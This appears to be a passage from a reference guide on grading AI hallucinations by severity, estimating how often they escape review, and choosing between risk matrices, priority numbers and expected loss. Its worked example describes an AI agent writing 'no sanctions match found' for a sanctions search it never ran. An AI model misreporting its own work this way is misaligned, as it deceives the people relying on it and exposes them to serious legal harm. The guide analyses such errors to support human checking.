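People who know the work can test validity by grading a sample without seeing the model's grades, then looking closely at any serious case the model graded as minor. Their grades are not a perfect standard, though. The GPs in the study by Moramarco and colleagues reached an alpha of only 0.54 on how many incorrect statements a note contained, below the usual minimum of 0.667. Lommel and colleagues argue that disagreement between linguists, even over a single segment, comes more from the ambiguity of language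 than from poor training.

Their main remedy is to judge longer samples, on which trained reviewers tend to agree. That works for rating a translator but not for deciding how dangerous one invented sentence is. For small samples, they describe the American Translators Association's certification exam, in which two reviewers mark each page. A good rule for any invented claim that might have serious consequences is to have two people grade it separately and give written reasons.

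### A grading procedure

The procedure below is this reference's own combination of the useful parts of these scales. Nobody has yet tested how well graders agree when they use it. The grader takes one item from the record, assumes that the claim is false and that its reader believes it, and answers six questions.

1. Who would act on the claim? "The finance team" is a useful answer and "users" is not.
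2. What would they do that they wouldn't otherwise have done? Skipping a step counts as doing something.
3. What is the worst credible result? A result is credible if someone who knows the work can write down the steps that lead to it and none of them requires a freak coincidence.
4. Can anyone reverse it, and at what cost?
5. How many people would it harm?
6. How long would it take for someone to discover the error after acting on it?

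The grader sets the severity level according to the result of the error and how reversible that result is. If the error would harm many people or stay hidden for a long time, the grader should consider raising the severity by one level.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Slight | Nobody would act differently, or someone could put things right in minutes |
| Moderate | Somebody would lose time or money or receive a worse service, but could recover fully at an affordable cost |
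| Serious | A person or organisation would suffer a substantial loss, and recovery would be slow, expensive or incomplete |
| Critical | Somebody could die, suffer permanent injury or lose their liberty, or an organisation could commit a serious offence or collapse |

Each organisation should attach sums of money to these levels before it grades anything, because a loss of £50,000 might close a café but would hardly affect an airline.

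A grader can easily count existing precautions twice. A check that might expose the claim before anyone acts on it affects the escape probability, so it should not lower the severity grade. A safeguard that limits the damage afterwards can lower the grade, provided it would still work if everyone believed the claim. How often the model makes such an error doesn't affect the grade, because graders estimate likelihood separately.

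The grader should also check any later statements that rely on an invented one. A wrong unit price may look harmless where it first appears but cause a serious error in the total at the end of a tender.

### Grading the Orvane memo

For the five items in the Orvane memo, the procedure gives these grades.

| Item | Who would act, and how | Worst credible result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong middle initial | A clerk copies it into the contract | Someone has to correct the contract | Slight |
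| Non-existent judgment | The purchasing director doesn't ask about past defects | A batch of castings is faulty, and the buyer sends it back and waits for replacements | Moderate |
| Revenue overstated tenfold | The finance team accepts Orvane as the only supplier and pays for moulds in advance | Orvane runs out of cash as it expands, and pump production stops for months | Serious |
| Invented quotation | The finance team doesn't ask how much Orvane depends on its largest customer | That customer leaves, Orvane fails and pump production stops for months | Serious |
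| "No sanctions match found" | The finance team pays Orvane without a search | The buyer makes illegal payments to a company under sanctions and faces prosecution | Critical |

The sanctions line has this grade partly because the error would be hard to discover. Orvane could deliver good castings for years without giving anyone a reason to search the lists, and the buyer can't undo payments already made. The buyer's bank may also screen payments, but it could miss a company sanctioned only because of who owns it.

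A text-based scale would probably produce a different order. The judgment is the most elaborate invention, with a court, a year and an outcome, while the sanctions line is four words. Hong and colleagues' levels would barely separate the five items, because the memo states them all confidently.

The grade is a close call between moderate and serious. A casting with a hidden flaw can pass inspection and crack a year later, when the pump is in a customer's factory. By then the buyer might have sold hundreds of pumps with the same flaw. A director who thinks a court has examined complaints about Orvane and dismissed them has little reason to call its former customers, and those calls might have revealed the problem. The director might also accept a weaker warranty. On this argument the item is serious, because the flaw could affect many pumps and be discovered late.

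One reason to grade the invented judgment as moderate is that the purchasing director reads the memo but the engineers who test incoming castings don't. They will test Orvane's castings as strictly as anyone else's, whatever the director believes. The fact that the judgment doesn't exist also doesn't suggest that Orvane ever supplied a defective part, and the engineers look for most of the faults that would have worried a former customer.

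Moderate seems right as long as the engineers test the castings independently. If the buyer planned to rely on Orvane's own quality certificates, or sent the memo to the engineers to help them decide how many castings to test, that safeguard would disappear and the grade should be serious. If the pumps carried toxic chemicals, the grade should be critical. Two graders could reasonably disagree about the testing arrangements, but they can check them.

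### The worst credible outcome or the expected one

The procedure grades the worst credible outcome. The alternative is to grade the expected outcome, which is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by probability.

Suppose a hotel website lists free parking that an AI system invented, and 1,000 guests believe it. 900 arrive without a car and lose nothing, 95 pay £20 to park elsewhere, and five give up on the trip and lose £300 each. The expected loss is £3.40 per guest, which is a good basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing such errors because the losses are small, the company can refund them, and there are enough guests for the average to be informative.

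The same calculation is misleading for the sanctions line, because a company making a single decision can't rely on the average. Suppose one supplier in 1,000 is under sanctions and the penalty for paying it is £5 million. The expected loss is £5,000 per supplier, which looks like a routine business expense, but almost all buyers would lose nothing and about one in 1,000 would face a ruinous penalty and possibly a criminal trial.

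The worst credible outcome is the better basis for grading severity when the harm is irreversible, when the person harmed couldn't absorb it, or when the decision happens only once. It is also better when nobody has reliable probabilities, which is common with new systems. The expected outcome works better for frequent, small and reversible losses, and for comparing systems that do the same job. When the two lead to different grades, the grader should record both, and the worst credible outcome should determine whether a person must check the claim before anyone acts on it.

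Grading by the worst outcome can make every error critical, because with enough imagination any error can lead to a death. The wrong middle initial could send a letter to the wrong Helen Marsh, who might crash her car on the way to return it. If graders accept stories like that, the grades no longer help anyone decide what to check first. Requiring graders to write down each step prevents most of this, because a colleague can strike out any step that wouldn't ordinarily happen. By contrast, the path from "no sanctions match found" to an illegal payment has only two ordinary steps, approving the supplier and paying its invoices, and the finance team does both every week.

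## Estimating how often it happens and whether it will be caught

The line "no sanctions match found" has the highest severity grade in the Orvane memo. The buyer can't tell from that grade how often agents report searches they never ran, or whether anyone at the company would notice. Published hallucination rates don't establish the frequency either, since they range from about 1% to more than 50%, largely because the tests measure different things.

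### Why published rates differ

One reason is the unit. A 2025 chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives two rates for each of four models.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

o3 looks slightly better than GPT-4o when you count claims and slightly worse when you count responses. If someone quotes "13%" for one model and "22%" for another, the gap may arise because one figure is a share of claims and the other a share of responses.

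The difficulty of the material matters even more. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that ranks models by the share of their document summaries that contain a hallucination. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives GPT-5 a rate of 1.4% on that leaderboard in 2025. Vectara then switched to a tougher set of documents. In May 2026, according to the blog CodingFleet, the newer GPT-5.5 scored 9.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 12.0%. Because the documents changed, these scores don't show that OpenAI's models had become six times worse at summarising.

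Some developers deliberately choose hard cases. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports testing its model on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and warns that the resulting rates should be much higher than those in everyday use. By contrast, when Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about the author's own biography, several, including the GPT-5 family, invented nothing.

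A model tested without web access has to recall facts from training, while a model with access can look them up but may misread a page or rely on an inaccurate one. A hallucination rate measured without web access is therefore a poor guide to a product that can search the web. Müller and colleagues conclude from the research on retrieval that it reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. They add that citations may raise users' trust more than they raise accuracy, because a system can display a citation more easily than a reader can verify it.

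Abstentions cause the most confusion, because a tester can divide the wrong answers by all the questions or only by some of them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall run by a company that compares AI models, uses this definition:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out correct answers. The rate therefore measures what a model does when it can't give the right answer, and it can be high for a model that is rarely wrong. A model that answers 98 out of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%.

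Even with all of this fixed, a test's settings can change the result. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its web page first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies to show that the figure changed to 2% later that day and back to 4.2% by the next evening. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That is reasonable, but a few points is a lot when the rate is only 4%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, complained to Forlini that the system card doesn't even give the number of test items.

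### Where current models stand

Results are most useful when they give the correct, wrong and unanswered shares separately. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives the wrong share. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting led both lists, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

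The table also includes two other sets of results. The Fable 5.1 results come from an earlier snapshot by Artificial Analysis, taken before the company removed questions that had become too easy. The Claude Mythos Preview results come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's April 2026 guide to the tests, which Anthropic ran without web search. The missing shares were again calculated by subtraction.

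| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | No full answer | Wrong as a share of everything not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, multilingual test | 33% | 12% | 55% | 18% |

Mythos Preview correctly answered far fewer of the questions on the multilingual test than on 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions written by people, yet it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers because it abstained much more often. Its error rate depended both on how many questions it could answer correctly and on whether it abstained when it couldn't.

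Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 4%. Fable 5.2's rate is about fourteen times as high, at 57%, but these rates count only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so they overstate the difference in how often the models give wrong answers overall. The third-highest net score was 64, so neither Gemini model can have scored higher than that. With a hallucination rate of 4%, their accuracy can be no more than about 66%. They must therefore have left at least about a third of the questions without a full answer, and they answered between 1% and 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable.

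The choice between the models depends on how heavily wrong answers should be penalized. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer. Raising the penalty to nine points, to match a 90% confidence target, lowers Fable's score from 67 to about −29. With the same penalty, a Gemini model would stay above zero if it answered more than about 27% of the questions correctly.

A low hallucination rate alone is not a reason to recommend a model, because a model can achieve one by declining to answer almost everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, and in the earlier snapshot the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. Conversely, *Behold Mythos!* notes that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucinations.

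Progress has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. But a new version of a model doesn't always make fewer errors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A company that upgrades its model should therefore measure the error rate again.

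The buyer of castings cannot use any of these figures as a rate for invented sanctions searches, because they concern short factual questions. They transfer just as badly to clinical notes or legal research. They can help an organisation choose which models to try, but it has to estimate the likelihood from a sample of its own documents and state the unit.

### From claims to documents

A rate per claim can sound small and still spoil many documents. Suppose 1% of claims are wrong and a memo contains 40 claims. If the errors are independent, each claim has a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times:

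chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

So one memo in three contains an error. With 100 claims the figure is 63%.

Errors in real documents are seldom independent, because one invention leads to others. The overstated revenue in the Orvane memo also produced a false statement about the size of the contract. Dependence doesn't change the average of 0.4 errors per memo, but it changes how the errors are spread across memos.

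| How the errors fall | Memos with at least one error |
|---|---|
| No memo has more than one | 40% |
| Independently | 33% |
| In groups of four related claims | 10% |
| All 40 claims are wrong together, or none are | 1% |

The true share of affected memos could therefore be higher or lower than 33%. When errors are dependent, one usually makes others more likely, which lowers the share of affected memos but increases the average number of errors in each.

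Errors also cluster in harder documents. Suppose a quarter of the suppliers have confusing accounts, and the agent gets 4% of claims wrong for those suppliers and none for the rest. The average is still 1%, but only 20% of all memos contain an error, compared with 80% of memos about the difficult suppliers. An organisation that can recognise those cases in advance should send them to a person.

OpenAI's chart shows how far off the simple calculation can be. GPT-4o made 6.8 correct claims per response, which at an error rate of 12.9% implies about 7.8 claims in total. If errors were independent, about 66% of responses would contain at least one wrong claim, but the chart gives 20.6%. The gap is partly because the chart counts only responses with a major error. Clustering of errors may explain some of the rest, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

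### What a clean test proves

A team that checks 300 claims for hallucinations and finds none can conclude, at the usual 95% level of confidence, only that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 claims would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the true rate after n trials without an error could still be as high as about 3/n. To support a claim of less than one error in 1,000, the team would need 3,000 trials without an error.

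The rule assumes independent trials. If the 300 claims came from only ten memos, and errors tended to affect whole memos, the evidence would be closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten clean trials are compatible with a true rate of about 26%. A sample drawn from the easiest work is also weaker evidence than its size suggests.

When a test does find errors, its size also affects how precisely it measures the error rate, so it matters that OpenAI's system card leaves out the number of items. On a test with 500 items, a rate of 4.2% means 21 errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8% to 6.3%. With 5,000 items, the range narrows to about 3.7% to 4.8%.

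### How well people notice

An invention does harm only if somebody believes it, so we also need to estimate how often readers notice. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested this on 419 people in the United States. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: a genuine one, one with a subtle falsehood and one with a gross falsehood. For example, one question was what colour the sun is when seen from space. The genuine answer was white, the subtle fake was pale violet and the gross fake was neon green, a "closely guarded secret of space agencies".

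Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half also saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| Answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Detected, no warning | Detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
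| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Grossly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

People could tell the three kinds apart on average, but without a warning they missed three-quarters of the subtle fakes and about half of the gross ones. The warning helped a little, but people still missed 68% of the subtle fakes. It didn't make them distrust genuine answers, and it had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared false ones. A company that relies on a disclaimer under the chat window should expect a similarly small benefit.

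The results also suggest a weakness in the text-based severity scales. The inventions that stray furthest from the facts are the easiest to notice, so a scale that ranks them as most severe may direct attention away from the ones that go unnoticed.

These percentages can't be used directly as escape probabilities. The participants had no special knowledge and nothing at stake, and they typically spent 16 minutes on the whole session, less than a minute per answer. The researchers also got GPT-3.5 to write the fakes deliberately by presenting the task as a game. A current model's accidental errors could be harder to spot because its prose is better, or easier if the reader knows the subject.

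In the 2026 study of the System Hallucination Scale, Müller and colleagues looked at the same problem from the user's side. They had 193 people without professional AI experience use two of five chatbots for 15 minutes each. The participants asked some questions they knew the answers to and some trick questions about people or events that don't exist. After each session they rated ten statements, such as "The response was factually reliable". The statements come in opposed pairs, one for each of five qualities, and the scores run from −1 to +1.

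The chatbots scored 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.18 for the reliability of their sources and 0.09 for how openly they presented errors. Users agreed in 23% of the 386 ratings that the chatbot had frequently given false information, and in 44% that it had presented false information confidently and misleadingly. So users were less troubled by the number of errors than by being unable to recognise them.

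However, nobody checked the chatbots' answers, so the study measures perceived reliability and can't yield a hallucination rate. It also used trick questions to provoke errors and tested free versions of the chatbots from autumn 2025. The scale's designers acknowledge that users can't report errors they don't notice, so a system whose errors are perfectly disguised would get an excellent score. Müller and colleagues propose a further study in which experts would check the facts in at least 200 conversations that users had also rated. If the two sets of scores correlated at less than 0.20, they say, the scale should be renamed or restructured.

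Professionals know more than these participants, but expertise doesn't guarantee that they will catch errors. The scholars in *An Expert Schema* rarely caught false citation details, and Deloitte's trained staff missed invented references close to a deadline, though one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments from 2024 in which a language model's help made people better at checking claims, but worse when the model was convincingly wrong.

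Limited time reduces the share of errors a reviewer can catch. If a memo has 50 claims and each takes three minutes to look up, a full check takes two and a half hours. A reviewer with half an hour can check ten. If they pick those ten at random, they will miss 80% of the errors on average, even if every check is perfect. It is better to ask the severity questions about every claim first, then check the ten that could do the most damage.

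### What automatic detectors can do

Software can check every claim without fatigue. Where a trusted reference exists, a program can compare the text with it, but even the search-based checker by Zheng and colleagues accepted 36–42% of unsupported claims. Where there is no reference, developers often check consistency instead, on the assumption that a model's answers will stay the same across repeated attempts if it has learned the fact and vary if it hasn't.

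Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known version. It works in four steps:

1. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "2014" and "She joined in 2014" belong together.
3. It calculates the share of answers in each group, p, and from these the entropy, −Σ p ln p.
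4. It flags the answer if the entropy exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets using questions with known answers.

Suppose the question is when Helen Marsh joined Orvane. If all ten answers mean 2014, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If five say 2014, three say 2012 and two say 2016, the entropy is about 1.03. Ten different years would give the maximum for ten answers, 2.30. Grouping by meaning matters because a program that compared only the words would count a change of phrasing as uncertainty.

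Consistency is only a proxy for truth, so these methods miss errors that a model makes consistently, as Müller and colleagues point out. If the model reads an Orvane brochure that misprints the date as 2012, all ten answers will be 2012 and the entropy will be 0. The same happens when the training text repeats a popular misconception, or when the model misreads a table in the same way each time. The two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues, a simpler consistency test, left each model with roughly a third to two-thirds as many wrong answers as before.

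A separate language model can also check outputs for hallucinations. In Monperrus's biography test, the best judges identified known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of real errors that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The score is high, but the facts of one person's life are unusually clear-cut. On speech transcripts, which are messier, GPT-4o mini missed more than a third of the inventions.

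Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of claims are wrong, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 claims, it will catch nine of the ten errors and flag about 50 correct claims. Only about 15% of its alarms will be real, and a reviewer who has dismissed 20 false alarms may well dismiss the next real one.

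### Estimating the escape probability

An organisation can measure its escape probability by inserting false claims into documents, putting the documents through the normal checks and counting how many of the claims go undetected. The false claims should resemble inventions the system has produced, and the reviewers shouldn't know which documents contain them. Somebody must remove any claims the checks missed before the documents go any further.

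If reviewers miss 6 of 20 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but with so few errors the true rate could be between about 15% and 50%. If they miss 30 of 100, the range narrows to between about 22% and 40%.

The alternative is an audit, in which an expert with plenty of time rechecks a sample of approved documents. If the normal review caught 14 real errors and the audit finds another six, the review missed at least 30% of the errors, and the audit may have missed others. Audits have the advantage of using real errors, but they take longer when errors are rare.

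Each kind of invention needs its own estimate. A reviewer with a court database will catch the invented judgment in the Orvane memo, but the evidence against the sanctions line is in the agent's log. If nobody opens the log, the escape probability for that line is close to 100%, and an average over all kinds of error would hide this.

When a document goes through several checks, the probability that an error escapes them all is the first check's miss rate multiplied by each later check's miss rate for the errors that reach it. If a detector misses 40% of errors and a reviewer misses 60% of those the detector let through, the escape probability is 24%. The reviewer's miss rate for all errors might be only 30%, because the errors that a detector misses are often the plausible ones. Using that rate instead would give an escape probability of 12%, half the correct figure.

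The same problem arises with two human reviewers. Suppose each misses 30% of errors. If they worked independently, only 9% would get past both. Now suppose both check the memo against the agent's own summary of Orvane's accounts, which repeats 20 of every 100 errors, including the £420 million revenue figure. Neither reviewer can catch those 20, however careful they are. Each also misses ten of the other 80, independently of the other, so about 21 of every 100 errors get past both.

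| Errors, out of 100 | Missed by one reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that the summary repeats | 20 | 20 |
| 80 others | 10 | 1.25 |
| All | 30 | 21.25 |

The second reviewer lowers the escape probability from 30% to 21%, but even a hundred more reviewers reading the same summary could not get it below 20%. An AI checker that reads the summary has the same limit.

Comparing the two reviewers' findings won't reveal the problem. The standard method for estimating how many errors remain, which biologists also use to count fish, relies on the overlap between the two lists. If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14 different errors, so only one seems to be left. But the method assumes that each reviewer could have found any error. Errors that the summary repeats appear on neither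 list, so the estimate leaves them out.

The remedy is to give one reviewer the filed accounts. With 40 claims per memo, a 1% error rate and a 21% chance that an error escapes review, about one error reaches the buyer for every 12 memos. If using the accounts made the two reviewers' misses independent, that would fall to one for every 28.

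## Combining the grades into a decision on professional use

The buyer of castings can now estimate how severe each kind of invention would be, how often it occurs and how likely it is to escape the checks, but the company still has to decide whether to use the agent. Organisations usually combine such estimates in a risk matrix, a risk priority number or an expected loss. These methods can rank the same errors differently, so the choice of method can change the decision.

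### The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other, and a colour or label in each cell shows how to respond. Pharmaceutical Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* gives an example with five levels of each. In that example, a catastrophic failure is unacceptable at every likelihood except the lowest, and a negligible one is never unacceptable. In many of the other cells, the organisation must make the risk as low as reasonably possible.

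A matrix is quick to fill in and helps colleagues discuss risks they might otherwise ignore. It has no separate rating for detection, so a team that grades invented outputs should define likelihood as the share of documents that contain an invention the checks missed.

The main weakness of matrices is that they rank risks badly. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. This is because the cell borders are horizontal and vertical, while points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve if risk is probability multiplied by loss. Each cell therefore contains a mixture of larger and smaller risks.

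Cox also worked out how much a careful choice of colours can help. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three requirements. Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. If probability and loss both rise gradually, the colour must not jump straight from green to red. Equal risks must not be red in one cell and green in another. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid in green, yellow and red meets all three:

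| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

Even this grid can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose it divides both probability and losses of up to £90,000 into equal thirds. An invention that goes undetected in 30% of documents and costs £80,000 each time is green, although it costs an average of £24,000 per document. One that goes undetected in 40% of documents and costs £40,000 each time is yellow, although its average is only £16,000.

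The bottom row, which covers rare errors, is all green, so an error that could kill somebody gets the same colour as a spelling mistake. The matrix in Pharmaceutical Online breaks Cox's rules here because it does not rate an unlikely catastrophe as acceptable. This is reasonable for an organisation that wants to guard against the worst credible outcome as well as the average one.

Cox warns that matrices can be "worse than useless" when the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare. Suppose a simpler matrix sets thresholds at a probability of 50% and a loss of £50,000, and rates an error as low if it falls below both and medium if it exceeds one. An invention that escapes detection in 60% of documents and costs £15,000 is medium, with an average loss of £9,000. One that escapes detection in 40% of documents and costs £35,000 is low, with an average loss of £14,000. The matrix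 ranks this pair in the wrong order, whereas a random ranking would be right half the time. A system that makes many small slips and a few serious inventions could easily produce such pairs.

### The risk priority number

Engineers who use FMEA have traditionally rated severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplied the ratings. The product, called the risk priority number, ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. This method includes detection, but it can rank a catastrophic error below a trivial one.

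| Error | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, rare and usually caught | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Trivial, fairly common and often missed | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

In *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, Wheeler (2011) explains that the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times as bad. If the 10 stands for a loss of £5 million and the 2 for a loss of £100, the first loss is 50,000 times as large.

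Wheeler also shows that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different numbers, so very different problems can tie. Under the car industry's own criteria, a hazardous fault that occurs without warning and a flaw in a car's appearance can both score 360 when each affects about one car in three. They tie because engineers have a fairly good chance of catching the hazardous fault before production and no chance of catching the cosmetic one.

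Wheeler suggests instead rating each factor from 1 to 5 and writing the digits side by side, with severity first. The catastrophic error in the table might become 511 and the trivial one 133, so the catastrophic error now comes first. A reader commenting on the article asks whether 811 would really be a higher risk than 799 on a longer scale. The objection is fair, because the code ranks a slightly worse error that hardly ever happens above one that happens constantly and is hard to detect. The code is useful for deciding what to check first, but it can't show whether one system is safer than another overall.

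The car industry has since moved in the same direction. In 2019 its American and German trade bodies published a joint handbook that replaced the priority number with "Action Priority", a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority. Komatina, Marinković and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing PFMEA Decision-Making*, applied the table to the sewing of leather car upholstery at a factory in Serbia. Because the table puts severity first, one failure mode received high priority while another with a higher priority number received only medium. They still used the old number to help decide the order of repairs, since the new method has only three grades.

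### Expected loss

Expected loss avoids multiplying ranks because it uses real quantities:

expected loss = documents × likelihood × escape probability × loss per escaped invention

Suppose a company writes 1,000 memos a year and is choosing between two AI systems. The figures are hypothetical, and no memo has more than one invention of each kind.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Memos with a severe invention | 10 (1%) | 20 (2%) |
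| Severe inventions that escape (10%) | 1 | 2 |
| Loss at £50,000 each | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Memos with a minor invention | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) |
| Minor inventions that escape (50%) | 300 | 200 |
| Loss at £100 each | £30,000 | £20,000 |
| Expected loss per year | £80,000 | £120,000 |

System A produces 610 inventions a year and System B produces 420, but the damage from A's inventions costs £40,000 less. A buyer who compared only the hallucination rates would have chosen B. The example illustrates Reiter's point about damaging hallucinations.

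Weighting errors by severity doesn't necessarily correct the ranking. In their tests of image models, Zhou and colleagues give every test item a risk level from 1 to 5 and weight its hallucination score by that level when they average the scores. If severe inventions have a weight of 5 and minor ones a weight of 1, A scores 650 and B scores 500, so B still looks safer. The weight for a severe invention would have to exceed 20 to reverse the order, and a five-point scale is too narrow to reflect the difference between £100 and £50,000.

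The result depends heavily on the escape probability for severe inventions:

| Severe inventions that escape | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £35,000 | £30,000 |
| 2% | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| 10% | £80,000 | £120,000 |
| 30% | £180,000 | £320,000 |

If the checks caught more than 98% of severe inventions, B would be the better choice, because its minor errors cost less.

The table assumes that reviewers miss the same share of severe inventions from both systems. Suppose B's are mostly false revenue figures, which reviewers can easily compare with the accounts, and A's are mostly claims about searches that never took place. If reviewers miss 10% of A's severe inventions, B is safer once they miss less than 6% of B's. A company would struggle to measure such a difference, because if reviewers missed 10 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 5% to 18%.

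*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing ranks with ranges of values and probability distributions. The simplest way to do this is to calculate a low and a high estimate. If between 5% and 18% of severe inventions escape, and each one that escapes costs between £20,000 and £200,000, A's expected loss is between £40,000 and £390,000, and B's is between £40,000 and £740,000. These ranges are too wide for a budget. But as long as the two systems share an escape rate and a loss per escape, A is at least as safe as B throughout the range. A company can therefore be fairly sure that A is the better system, but still very unsure whether either is good enough.

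An expected loss can also hide rare disasters. Suppose one memo in 10,000 from System A contains an invention that would cost £10 million if it escaped, and 10% of these escape. This adds £100,000 a year to A's expected loss and makes B the better choice. But a trial of 1,000 memos would have about a 90% chance of containing no such invention, so the company would probably leave it out of the calculation. Even if the company included it, the average would hide the risk of a single ruinous loss, as it does for the sanctions line.

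Ordinary severe losses vary from year to year too. System B lets through an average of two severe inventions a year, but in any given year it has about a 14% chance of letting through none and a 32% chance of letting through three or more. A manager who sees none in the first year may conclude that the checks are unnecessary.

A sensible compromise is to first decide whether a check can reliably stop each kind of critical invention, then calculate the expected loss only for the less severe ones. A matrix can still help people list the risks, but they shouldn't use it to choose between two systems.

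### How sure a system should be before it answers

Severity also determines when a system should answer. If declining causes no loss, the system should answer when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), the same threshold as in the scoring of tests. Here L is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one. In the table below, a right answer saves £50 of someone's time. The last column assumes that a check catches 90% of wrong answers, which reduces L to a tenth of its value, and ignores the cost of the check.

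| Loss from a wrong answer | L | Confidence needed without a check | Confidence needed with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 1 | 50% | 9% |
| £1,000 | 20 | 95% | 67% |
| £50,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% |
| £5 million | 100,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts that a test's penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That is a good reason to use arbitrary thresholds in a general test. But an organisation choosing a system for one task usually knows who will use the answers and for what, so it can at least estimate L.

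For serious errors, however, the organisation can't easily verify that the system meets the threshold. By the rule of three, confirming a 99.9% threshold takes about 3,000 answers without an error, and a 99.999% threshold takes about 300,000. The model's own confidence is therefore a useful filter for minor errors, but somebody has to check any answer where an error would be serious.

### The cost of checking and the human alternative

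A check is worth adding only if it prevents more loss than it costs. Suppose a second reviewer spends half an hour on each of System A's memos at £60 an hour, which costs £30,000 a year. If this cuts the escape rate for severe inventions from 10% to 3%, it prevents £35,000 of losses, so it is barely worthwhile. If the reviewer instead spends ten minutes per memo checking only the claims that could do severe damage, and catches just as many severe inventions, the check prevents the same losses for £10,000.

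The company also has to compare the system with its own analysts, who also make mistakes. Suppose severe errors occur in 0.5% of the analysts' memos and minor ones in 30%. Reviewers trust their colleagues, so 20% of the severe errors and half of the minor ones get past review. At the same cost per error, the expected loss is £65,000 a year. If a memo costs £300 with an analyst and £120 with System A, including the existing review, using System A saves £180,000 a year but adds £15,000 in expected losses.

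An organisation that refuses to use AI also takes a risk. NIST warns that experts may be unnecessarily "averse" to generative AI and so deprive themselves or others of its benefits. If the analysts' errors cost £100,000 a year, rejecting System A would be both more expensive and more dangerous than using it. This comparison is fair only if the same people check both sets of memos by the same standard, since errors in human work often go uncounted.

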